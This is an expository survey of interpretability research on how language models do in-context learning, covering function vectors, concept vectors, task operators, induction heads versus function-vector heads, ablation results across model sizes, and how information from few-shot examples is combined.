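With this calculated vector and no examples, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with the vector extracted from prompts about the last capital, and 32% with ten ordinary examples. The calculated vector for capitalising the first letter of the last word scored 95%, but those for French translation and antonyms scored 6% and 7%. In Llama 2 13B, the calculated vector for the last capital scored 37%, about half the extracted vector's score. So choosing an item and transforming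 it seem to be separable in some cases, but it is hard to predict which.

### The same relation in different formats

The twenty layouts differed only in labels and separators, such as "question" and "answer" in place of Q and A. Without examples, GPT-J averaged 40% across them with the vector and 6% without it, and scores varied considerably between layouts. The vector also works in running text, so it might represent the relation itself, independent of how the prompt presents it, but layouts this similar are limited evidence for that.

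Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format much more. They tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tense, plurals, categories (apple → fruit) and effects (rain → wet). Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, where the model had to give the letter of the right option. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

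The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, but vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Unrelated vectors with thousands of numbers are usually close to right angles too, so by this measure the antonym vectors from the two types of question had almost nothing in common. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own cluster when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so answering with a letter doesn't fully explain the difference.

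The team then looked for heads whose output depended on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they calculated the cosine between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They scored the head by the rank correlation between these cosines and a table that had a 1 for pairs with the same relation and a 0 for all others. The concept vector is the sum of the best heads' outputs. In all four models, the top five heads by this score and the top five by Todd and colleagues' score had no heads in common. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads. Both kinds of head occur at similar depths.

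Concept vectors cluster by relation across formats, but this is partly guaranteed because the researchers chose the heads for this property. A better test is to add the vectors to a run and measure their effect. The researchers gave the models prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English–French pairs, so that the query could continue either task. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the first token of the French "salé" a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most from antonym vectors taken from each format.

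| Format behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | beginnings of French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts led the model to give antonyms in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts led it to start an answer such as "(a)". The concept vector favoured the English antonym each time. The contrast is clearest in this example because the researchers had tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across all the relations, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format, but their effects were more consistent when the format changed.

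The prompt also seems to determine the language of the answer when concept vectors are used. When the antonym pairs were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts led the model towards the Spanish antonym.

Without examples, however, concept vectors had almost no effect. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains but, unlike function vectors, cannot introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues therefore distinguish the heads that drive few-shot answers from the heads that represent the relation most abstractly. The experiments don't show whether the more abstract heads detect the relation and pass it to the heads that drive the answers, or belong to a separate backup route.

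Vectors at right angles can still have similar effects. The researchers averaged head outputs over multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into disrupted open prompts in English. Inserting the best head's average raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, compared with 0.41 when the averages came from French open prompts. The best gain from English open prompts to multiple-choice ones was only 0.02. So a function vector's information about the relation is of some use in other formats. Later layers may respond to more than one direction, which the cosine between two vectors doesn't measure.

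### What a single added vector cannot do

Dong and colleagues examined the limits of added vectors mathematically in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. As Xiong and colleagues summarise the result, they prove that an additive task vector can implement only rank-one predictors. A linear map W has rank one if it can be written as

W = a bᵀ, so that W x = a (b · x)

Every output is then a multiple of a, and the input x determines only which multiple. Such a map can't even swap two coordinates, because a swap sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), and these two outputs aren't multiples of the same vector.

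GPT-J scored 83% on capitals with a function vector, even though this limit, taken literally, would rule the task out because each country needs its own output. Language models are nonlinear, and the layers above the vector already store each country's capital, so the vector only has to select the relation. The limit probably matters more when the later layers have no stored mapping, or when the answer takes several steps to write.

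Xiong and colleagues compared an easy string task, putting text in upper case, with two harder ones, reversing a sequence and removing its repeats. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 128 test items per task and eight examples. On the easy task, all four models scored 100% with the examples in the prompt. With transferred hidden states, they scored 87% to 95%. With function vectors, three models scored 94% to 98%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 51%. Results on the harder tasks were much worse.

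| Task and model | Eight examples | Hidden state | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, Qwen3-4B | 44% | 2% | 0% | 39% |
| Reverse, Qwen3-8B | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Reverse, Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 1% | 2% | 31% |
| Reverse, Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Remove repeats, Qwen3-4B | 24% | 0% | 16% | 17% |
| Remove repeats, Qwen3-8B | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| Remove repeats, Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 2% | 2% | 24% |
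| Remove repeats, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |

The last column refers to the method that Xiong and colleagues propose. It starts from an exact property of attention. At any position after the examples, a head divides its attention between the examples and the rest of the text. Let w be the share that goes to the rest, u′ the output the head would have if it could attend only to the rest, and b the part of its output that comes from the examples. Then its actual output is

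u = w u′ + b

For example, suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, so that w = 0.3. If u′ = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1.4), its output is (0.6, 1.4). The examples therefore add information to the head's output and weaken the query's contribution. A task operator consists of the values of w and b for every head at many positions, averaged over several queries and applied to a prompt without examples. The averages are fixed, but the result still depends on the query because w multiplies the head's output on the current prompt.

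The formula holds for any head and any text, so it doesn't reveal a mechanism by itself. The experiment shows that averages of w and b from some queries also work on new ones. The result is substantial for reversal, where the operator scored within about 9 points of the eight examples in every model and scored higher twice. With 128 items, differences of a few points may be sampling error.

The operator could outperform a function vector for at least two reasons. It rescales the heads' outputs, and it acts at many more positions. Xiong and colleagues tested both in Qwen3-4B. When they applied the operator only to the fixed words of the prompt template, and not to the query's tokens or the generated answer, accuracy on reversal fell from 39% to 8%, while accuracy on the upper-case task stayed at 100%. Much of the improvement on reversal therefore comes from acting on the query's tokens and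 on each token of the answer, which a single vector added at the end of the prompt doesn't do.

They also tested the rescaling and the added part separately, using only the template positions, and each scored 0% on every word and string task. They conclude that an additive change alone is insufficient, but the test shows only that their particular additive version fails. Function vectors are purely additive and scored 95% on upper case in the same model.

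The choice of examples matters too. Across ten draws of new examples for removing repeats in Qwen3-8B, the operator averaged 63.9% (standard deviation 8.7 points) and the function vector 55.8% (standard deviation 5.8 points). The operator's advantage was statistically significant when both methods used the same draws, but a single vector still retains much of the ability on this task.

A vector can also depend on the query without changing the attention heads. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) ran models with and without examples, then fitted a matrix that uses the final hidden state without examples to predict how adding examples changes it. Multiplying that matrix by the state for a new query gives a vector for that query. On eight classification datasets, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over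 earlier methods, though classification results are weak evidence about tasks with open answers, such as naming capitals. Kwon and colleagues also suggest comparing the full output probabilities under the vector with those under real examples. This test is stricter than accuracy because two methods can produce the same top answer while ranking the other answers quite differently.

### Vectors improved by training

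The vectors described so far come directly from activations. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, start with a function vector and train it. They add the vector to the model's activations on a query such as "rich", measure how far the prediction is from the right answer, "poor", and adjust the vector to reduce the error, keeping the model's weights fixed. Training takes only 18 word pairs for capitals and ten for each of the more abstract relations.

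On the same six tasks as in Todd and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-J answered 5.1% of queries correctly without examples. Adding the original function vectors at layer 15 raised this to 42.3%, and adding the trained ones raised it to 75.2%. The gain from training would probably be smaller at a better layer. Layer 15 is more than halfway up GPT-J, past the layers where function vectors work best, and Todd and colleagues reported 57.5% at layer 9, though only for queries the model could answer with ten examples. In the two Llama models that Kang and colleagues tested, which have 7 and 8 billion weights, training the vectors raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

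These results show that a single vector can make GPT-J use much more of its knowledge than the original function vector does. They are weaker evidence about what happens in an ordinary few-shot prompt, because training may find a direction that the attention heads never produce. The original vectors do seem to lie near useful directions, since training that started from random numbers tended to give worse results.

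With trained vectors, similarities between the model's internal activations also matched human judgments more closely. People rate black–white as more similar to happy–sad than to happy–joyful, because black–white and happy–sad are both pairs of opposites. Kang and colleagues compared such ratings from two experiments with the similarity of activations in GPT-J one layer above the vector. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.61 without a vector, 0.78 and 0.67 with the original function vectors, and 0.79 and 0.83 with the trained ones. Training clearly improved on the original vectors only in the second experiment.

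For relations without a vector of their own, researchers combined trained vectors for 118 known relations. Given "nose : scent", they measured how probable each vector made "scent" as the continuation of "nose". They weighted the vectors by these probabilities, adjusted with a formula fitted to 2,430 practice analogies, and added the weighted sum to the model's activations as it processed "antenna : ?". On the SAT analogies, this raised accuracy by 18.6 points in GPT-J and 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to produce the missing word instead of choosing among five pairs as GPT-3 did, but an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most probable words.

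## Which attention heads few-shot answers depend on, by model size

Researchers test whether ordinary few-shot answers depend on function-vector heads by disabling these heads and counting how many answers the model still gets right. They have done the same with induction heads, which were the leading explanation of in-context learning before function vectors.

### The case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They weren't using the term in the few-shot sense. They measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text as the text goes on. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score compares the average loss at the 50th token with that at the 500th. Later researchers call it the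 token-loss difference and write it so that larger is better:

D = L(50) − L(500)

The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, D, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500, rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. A D of 0.4 means that the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Models with one layer can't normally form induction heads, and their D stayed low. It rose when the researchers changed the design so that each key could include information about the preceding token, which makes induction possible in a single layer.

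The team also removed heads from its smaller models. In those without MLPs, almost all of D came from induction heads. They didn't remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights, and called the evidence for those models correlational. They warned that models might learn to combine heads across layers at this point in training, which could produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

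The evidence for the 13-billion-weight model consists of examples of individual heads. One head attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another worked on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same pairing. Both heads also passed the test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. So induction heads can do more than literal copying, but these examples don't show how many correct answers depend on them.

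One of the team's own results fits poorly with a general theory of few-shot learning. D settled at about 0.4 regardless of model size, whereas GPT-3's gain from examples on the scrambled-word tasks grew steeply with size.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied OPT-66B, a much larger model with 66 billion weights and 4,608 heads. They estimated each head's importance on 14 datasets, mostly of reading and common-sense questions, and removed the least important heads first. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing the first 20% left most of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, and the score fell steeply only after 40%, so heads that match prefixes tend to be among the important ones. But the researchers never removed the induction heads on their own, so the overlap doesn't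 show that accuracy depends on induction.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens and fixed the outputs of the top 1% or 3% at their averages. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

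| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking 3% of heads this way reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 58.7% in Llama-3-8B and 61.2% in InternLM2-20B. The damage therefore comes largely from losing the induction pattern, at least on these artificial tasks.

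The effect extended to ordinary classification. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In all of these tasks, the answer is a label that already appears in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply it. The Peru prompt, however, doesn't contain "Lima", so no head can copy it from there. Crosbie and Shutova also noted that they couldn't tell from their experiments whether other mechanisms contribute, and they didn't check whether the heads they removed were also function-vector heads.

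### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) directly compares the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B.

Each head received two scores. The induction score is the head's attention to the correct earlier token in the repeated-token test, averaged over 1,000 random sequences of 50 tokens. The function-vector score is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect.

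Induction heads are the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads are the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, because a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks just as high by function-vector score. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

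Since function-vector heads are selected for their effect on few-shot tasks, testing them on the same tasks would favour them. The researchers therefore divided Todd and colleagues' 37 tasks at random, using 26 to find the heads and 11 for testing. They added eight new test tasks, such as capitalising the second letter of a word, for a total of 19. The models answered 100 prompts per test task, each containing ten examples, first with all heads intact and then with 1% to 20% of them fixed at their average output. Setting the outputs to zero or replacing them with those of random heads led to the same conclusions.

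They first removed heads by score alone. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found in other models. As more heads were removed, the two effects became more similar, but the two sets of heads also overlapped more, so it was unclear which property of the shared heads mattered.

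Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to separate induction heads from function-vector heads. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. To remove 51 induction heads, or 5% of the total, they would take the heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any that are among the top 20 function-vector heads. They would choose 51 function-vector heads the same way, skipping the top 20 induction heads.

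In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect. But that model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head and the exclusion hardly separates the two kinds. Its function-vector scores were also very low, so it may have no real function-vector heads.

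The exclusion spares only the top 2% of heads by the other score. Ablating the 20% of heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove many with moderately high function-vector scores, which makes the small loss of accuracy more striking. Likewise, ablating the function-vector heads probably removed many heads with above-average induction scores, which may have contributed to the resulting loss of accuracy.

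The scoring also favours function-vector heads. Researchers select these heads because changing them changes few-shot answers, but they select induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because those tasks have much the same format as the ones used to find the heads.

Other heads may also compensate for the removed ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which tested models on repeated random blocks, reports that removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from repetition. The lowest figures came from GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which clearly had other ways to copy. In Pythia 2.8B, the paper describes a group of 443 heads, more than twice as many as a 20% ablation would remove, in which induction heads are concentrated. A small loss therefore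 shows that a model can manage without the removed heads, but the intact model may still use them.

Grouping heads by one score can hide differences within the group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers". If some heads work against the answer that others promote, removing the whole group shows only their net effect. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* sorts heads into those that favour the permitted labels and those that favour the right label among them.

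### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference (D), measured on 10,000 texts, and got nearly the opposite result. In models with up to 160 million weights, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models with 345 million or more, removing induction heads reduced D more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

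Part of the reason is in the formula. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at position 50 by d(50) and at position 500 by d(500). Then

change in D = d(50) − d(500)

An ablation that does equal damage at both positions leaves D unchanged, however bad the damage is. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
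| Without function-vector heads | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.65 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

The model without function-vector heads predicts worse at both positions, but only the loss of induction heads shows up in D.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models when researchers removed 9% of the heads. Early in the text, after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions.

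Induction heads have more to copy later in a text, where more names and phrases have already appeared. Olsson and colleagues illustrated this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After induction heads formed, a model got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". Completing repeated names lowers the loss at late positions, but it doesn't help the model name a capital that the text hasn't mentioned.

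If the answer does depend on repeated tokens, induction heads are crucial even when performance is measured by accuracy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models learning to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

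Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues, who also did their ablations on small models, mainly because of the choice of measure. That can't explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that those results come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads, because in their own models the effect of removing induction heads mostly disappeared once they spared the function-vector heads. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since they tested neither Llama-3-8B nor InternLM2-20B. The tasks may matter as well, because both tables of labels in Crosbie and Shutova's tests rewarded copying "Foo" or "Bar" from the prompt.

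### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction heads, as researchers usually define them, copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia 6.9B.

Feucht and colleagues tested heads on words that the tokeniser splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens, repeated the string, and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to appear again. They then inserted that output into a run where the first half of the prompt held different tokens. A head that carries only the next token should raise the probability of "w". If a head's output raises the probability of "ax" one step later, the head has probably carried information about the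 whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token.

The rankings of token heads and concept heads had little overlap, and the two kinds of head attend to different tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window". Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where earlier layers have usually gathered information about the word's meaning.

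Feucht and colleagues then removed heads while the models completed lists. Each prompt gave ten words, followed by a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed them. Removing concept heads from Llama 2 7B reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on exact copying. Without token heads, the model could no longer copy random tokens, but it still did the other tasks. It could copy ordinary English words with either set of heads removed. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to repeat. Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form with the same meaning.

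These results support Yin and Steinhardt where their own method was weak, because Feucht and colleagues selected token heads by their effect on the model's predictions instead of their attention, and the models could still translate without them. The separation was less clear for single-token words, which token heads may also help translate. Removing token heads also gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B, the largest Pythia model Yin and Steinhardt studied.

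Concept scores and function-vector scores were weakly correlated across heads in all four models, and in each of the two Llama models the same head scored highest on both. But moving the outputs of concept heads and function-vector heads between prompts had different effects. Feucht and colleagues took concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 7B then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". When they moved function-vector heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

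In translation, concept heads seem to carry the word and function-vector heads seem to carry the task. Something similar may happen in the Peru prompt, where the model needs information about both the country and the relation at the last arrow. The list prompts are a little different because the model also has to find its place in a list of ten words, whereas in an ordinary few-shot prompt the query comes just before the answer.

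### Changes during training

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, which agrees with Niu and colleagues' finding that Pythia models learn to copy between steps 512 and 1,000. The induction heads' scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training.

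Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before strong function-vector heads did. Something else must therefore support few-shot answers early in training, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. Removing each kind of head from an early checkpoint would test this.

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, sometimes as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Feucht and colleagues saw a related change in OLMo 2 7B, where some of the best concept heads started out copying single tokens, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

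One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simpler mechanism first and replace it in some heads once a better one became available. This fits the order in which the two mechanisms appear and the fact that heads change from induction to function-vector but not back. However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every head has to go through an induction stage. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also reports function-vector heads in a model whose training discouraged induction.

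According to the other conjecture, a function-vector head does induction and something else. Its induction score would then fall because its attention is spread over more jobs, even though it can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt's main objection is that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still greatly damages few-shot performance. If performance depended on the combination, removing these heads should do less damage. The objection is weaker than it looks because "without high induction scores" only means outside the top 2%, and a head just below that cut-off may still do some induction. Its absolute score could also be close to zero, since most heads score low on both measures. We can't tell which is true from the published percentiles.

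### Results that don't follow model size

Larger models depend more on function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in function-vector scores as model size increased. Induction scores were similar at every size. The strongest individual function-vector heads were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights. Heads in these models output 256 and 128 numbers respectively, before conversion to the width of the residual stream, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. The researchers suggest that wide heads allow stronger function vectors.

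Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this explanation. Its function-vector scores were very low, although it matches Pythia 6.9B in number of layers, number of heads and head width, and has nearly as many weights. Yin and Steinhardt suspect a difference in architecture. Training is another possible cause, since Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, far fewer than Llama 2.

A model with a low score can still have function vectors. The score measures the effect of replacing one head at a time, which will be small if many heads carry the same information. When Yin and Steinhardt added whole function vectors to shuffled prompts, they restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, including Llama 2. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, whose heads are narrow for its size.

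The evidence for a trend with size also stops at 7 billion weights. InternLM2-20B is almost three times as large, but Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function-vector heads when they disabled heads in it, and Bansal and colleagues' work on OPT-66B predates function vectors.

A model's design can also affect how much its few-shot answers depend on each type of head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary transformer with "grown" models, which gain layers during training, and "looped" models, which run some of their layers more than once. In all three designs, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. But when researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads and kept the function-vector heads, the grown and looped models lost more accuracy than the ordinary one.

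## How information from several examples is combined

Function-vector heads supply the task at the last position of a prompt, but the evidence for the task is spread over all the examples. Before these heads can supply "capital of", the model has to relate Paris to France and Tokyo to Japan, and the results have to reach that position. The model might process each pair separately and combine the results only at the end, or it might use earlier pairs when it processes later ones.

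### Blocking a route between two positions

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, forming the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. The model scored at least 88% on each task with ten examples, and they chose such tasks so that any drop in performance would be easy to see. The results therefore don't cover tasks that models do badly, such as reversing words.

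Attention heads move information between positions through keys and values. The researchers block the route from one position to another by replacing the keys and values that the second position receives from the first, in every head and layer. The replacements come from a corrupted prompt that has random words in place of all the inputs and outputs but keeps the same separators and number of tokens.

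Suppose the researchers block the route from "Paris" to the last arrow in the Peru prompt. The heads at the last arrow then receive a random word's keys and values instead of those for "Paris". The heads at "Tokyo" still receive the real ones, so information about Paris can reach the last arrow through "Tokyo" unless they block that route too. To test a hypothesis about the whole process, the researchers block every route the hypothesis leaves out and count how many answers the model still gets right. This test is stricter than blocking one route and measuring the drop in accuracy, because the remaining routes must be enough for the model to answer correctly.

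The result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt used here keeps the separators in place, so a blocked route can still carry information about the prompt's layout. A route that matters only because it carries this information would therefore appear unnecessary.

### Separate examples and linked examples

The simplest hypothesis is that each output position receives information from its own input, and the last position receives information from all the outputs and the query. Under this hypothesis, "Paris" receives information from "France", and "Tokyo" from "Japan", but no information passes between the two pairs. With ten examples, these routes alone preserved at least 85% of the model's full accuracy on copying, past tenses and sports, but less than 60% on capitalising and country capitals.

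Bakalova and colleagues then allowed some routes between examples. For capitalising, each output could receive information from all earlier outputs. For past tenses, capital cities and sports, each input could receive information from the previous input, and each output from the previous output. Copying needed no further routes. The model now kept at least 90% of its full accuracy on every task. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples, for Gemma-2 2B and the larger models with 9 and 27 billion weights.

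| Task | 2B, intact | 2B, separate | 2B, linked | 9B, intact | 9B, separate | 9B, linked | 27B, intact | 27B, separate | 27B, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | not needed | 100 | 100 | not needed | 100 | 99 | not needed |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Athlete to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 | 96 | 85 | 93 | 97 | 86 | 94 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 | 90 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
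| Capitalising | 99 | 55 | 97 | 100 | 16 | 97 | 100 | 34 | 90 |

The larger models are the fairer test because the team chose the routes for each task using the 2B model's scores and didn't adjust them afterwards. The same routes still preserved at least 90% of the larger models' full accuracy. But in these models, the links between examples mattered much less for the capitals task and even more for the capitalising task, so their importance doesn't simply rise or fall with model size.

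The selected routes only partly describe even the 2B model. With five examples, they reached 75% accuracy on past tenses, compared with 93% for the intact model, and 66% on capitals, compared with 85%. Other routes also work. For capitals, accuracy rose from 41% to 81% when inputs could receive information from all earlier inputs, and to 82% when they could receive it from earlier outputs. The researchers chose the links between inputs because these create fewer paths to interpret. With only 100 test prompts per task, the researchers couldn't have detected small differences in accuracy.

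The team also looked for the individual heads that matter most, to locate these steps in the network. The paper calls the linking of examples contextualisation, and this stage mostly involves heads in the lower half of the layers. In the next stage, aggregation, heads in the middle and upper layers gather the results at the last position. Most of the top ten function-vector heads for each task take part in aggregation.

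### What the routes carry

Bakalova and colleagues tested what information a route carries by replacing its keys and values with ones from prompts that differed from the original in one respect. They did this only in the 2B model because the experiments take hours per task.

For the routes from the outputs to the last position, the researchers first used different but correct examples of the same task, such as Montenegro and Podgorica. Accuracy stayed the same, so the answer depends on task information from these routes and not on the particular words. The activations may well contain the words too, but the later computation doesn't require them. The researchers then used mismatched pairs, such as France and London. The model failed on four of the five tasks, even though the inputs and outputs were still of the right kind, such as countries and capitals. On the fifth task, naming an athlete's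 sport, accuracy stayed above 90% of its full value. For this task, it seems to be enough that the pairs consist of athletes and sports. This could be one reason why random labels do little harm in some few-shot experiments.

The links between examples carry less specific information. For capitals, accuracy fell substantially only when the replacement inputs on these links weren't countries or the replacement outputs weren't capitals. Using a wrong capital did no significant harm. The links seem to carry information about the expected kind of word, and without them the model more often copied a word from the prompt. Information that the inputs are countries affects the answer through both the later examples and the query. So when "Peru" follows three other countries, its representation may already be better suited to the task when the function-vector heads use it.

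### The function vector as a weighted sum

If the last position gathers task information from every example, the function vector might be a sum of contributions from the individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this in six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Todd and colleagues had averaged head outputs over many prompts, whereas this team computed a separate function vector v for each prompt. They then ran the prompt again, allowing the last position to attend only to the query and one example. This gave a vector v₁ for the first example, v₂ for the second, and so on. Finally, they looked for weights that make

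v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

If two examples have the invented vectors v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (1, 2), and the function vector for the whole prompt is (1.4, 1.2), then weights of 0.4 and 0.6 reproduce it exactly. A fit on one prompt would be little evidence, because with enough example vectors some combination will usually come close. The researchers therefore required the same weights to fit a whole batch of prompts, so w₂ is the weight for the second position in the prompt, whichever example appears there.

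In Gemma-2 2B, with three to ten examples, the weighted sums had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the real function vectors and explained at least 87.5% of their variation. Some of this agreement is expected, because a head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors, and vectors for the same task resemble one another. When Wang and colleagues used example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often between 0.80 and 0.85. The improvement over this level is therefore the evidence that the examples' individual contributions are summed. That improvement wasn't guaranteed, because each attention weight depends on the other examples in the prompt, and removing them could have changed the weights differently each time.

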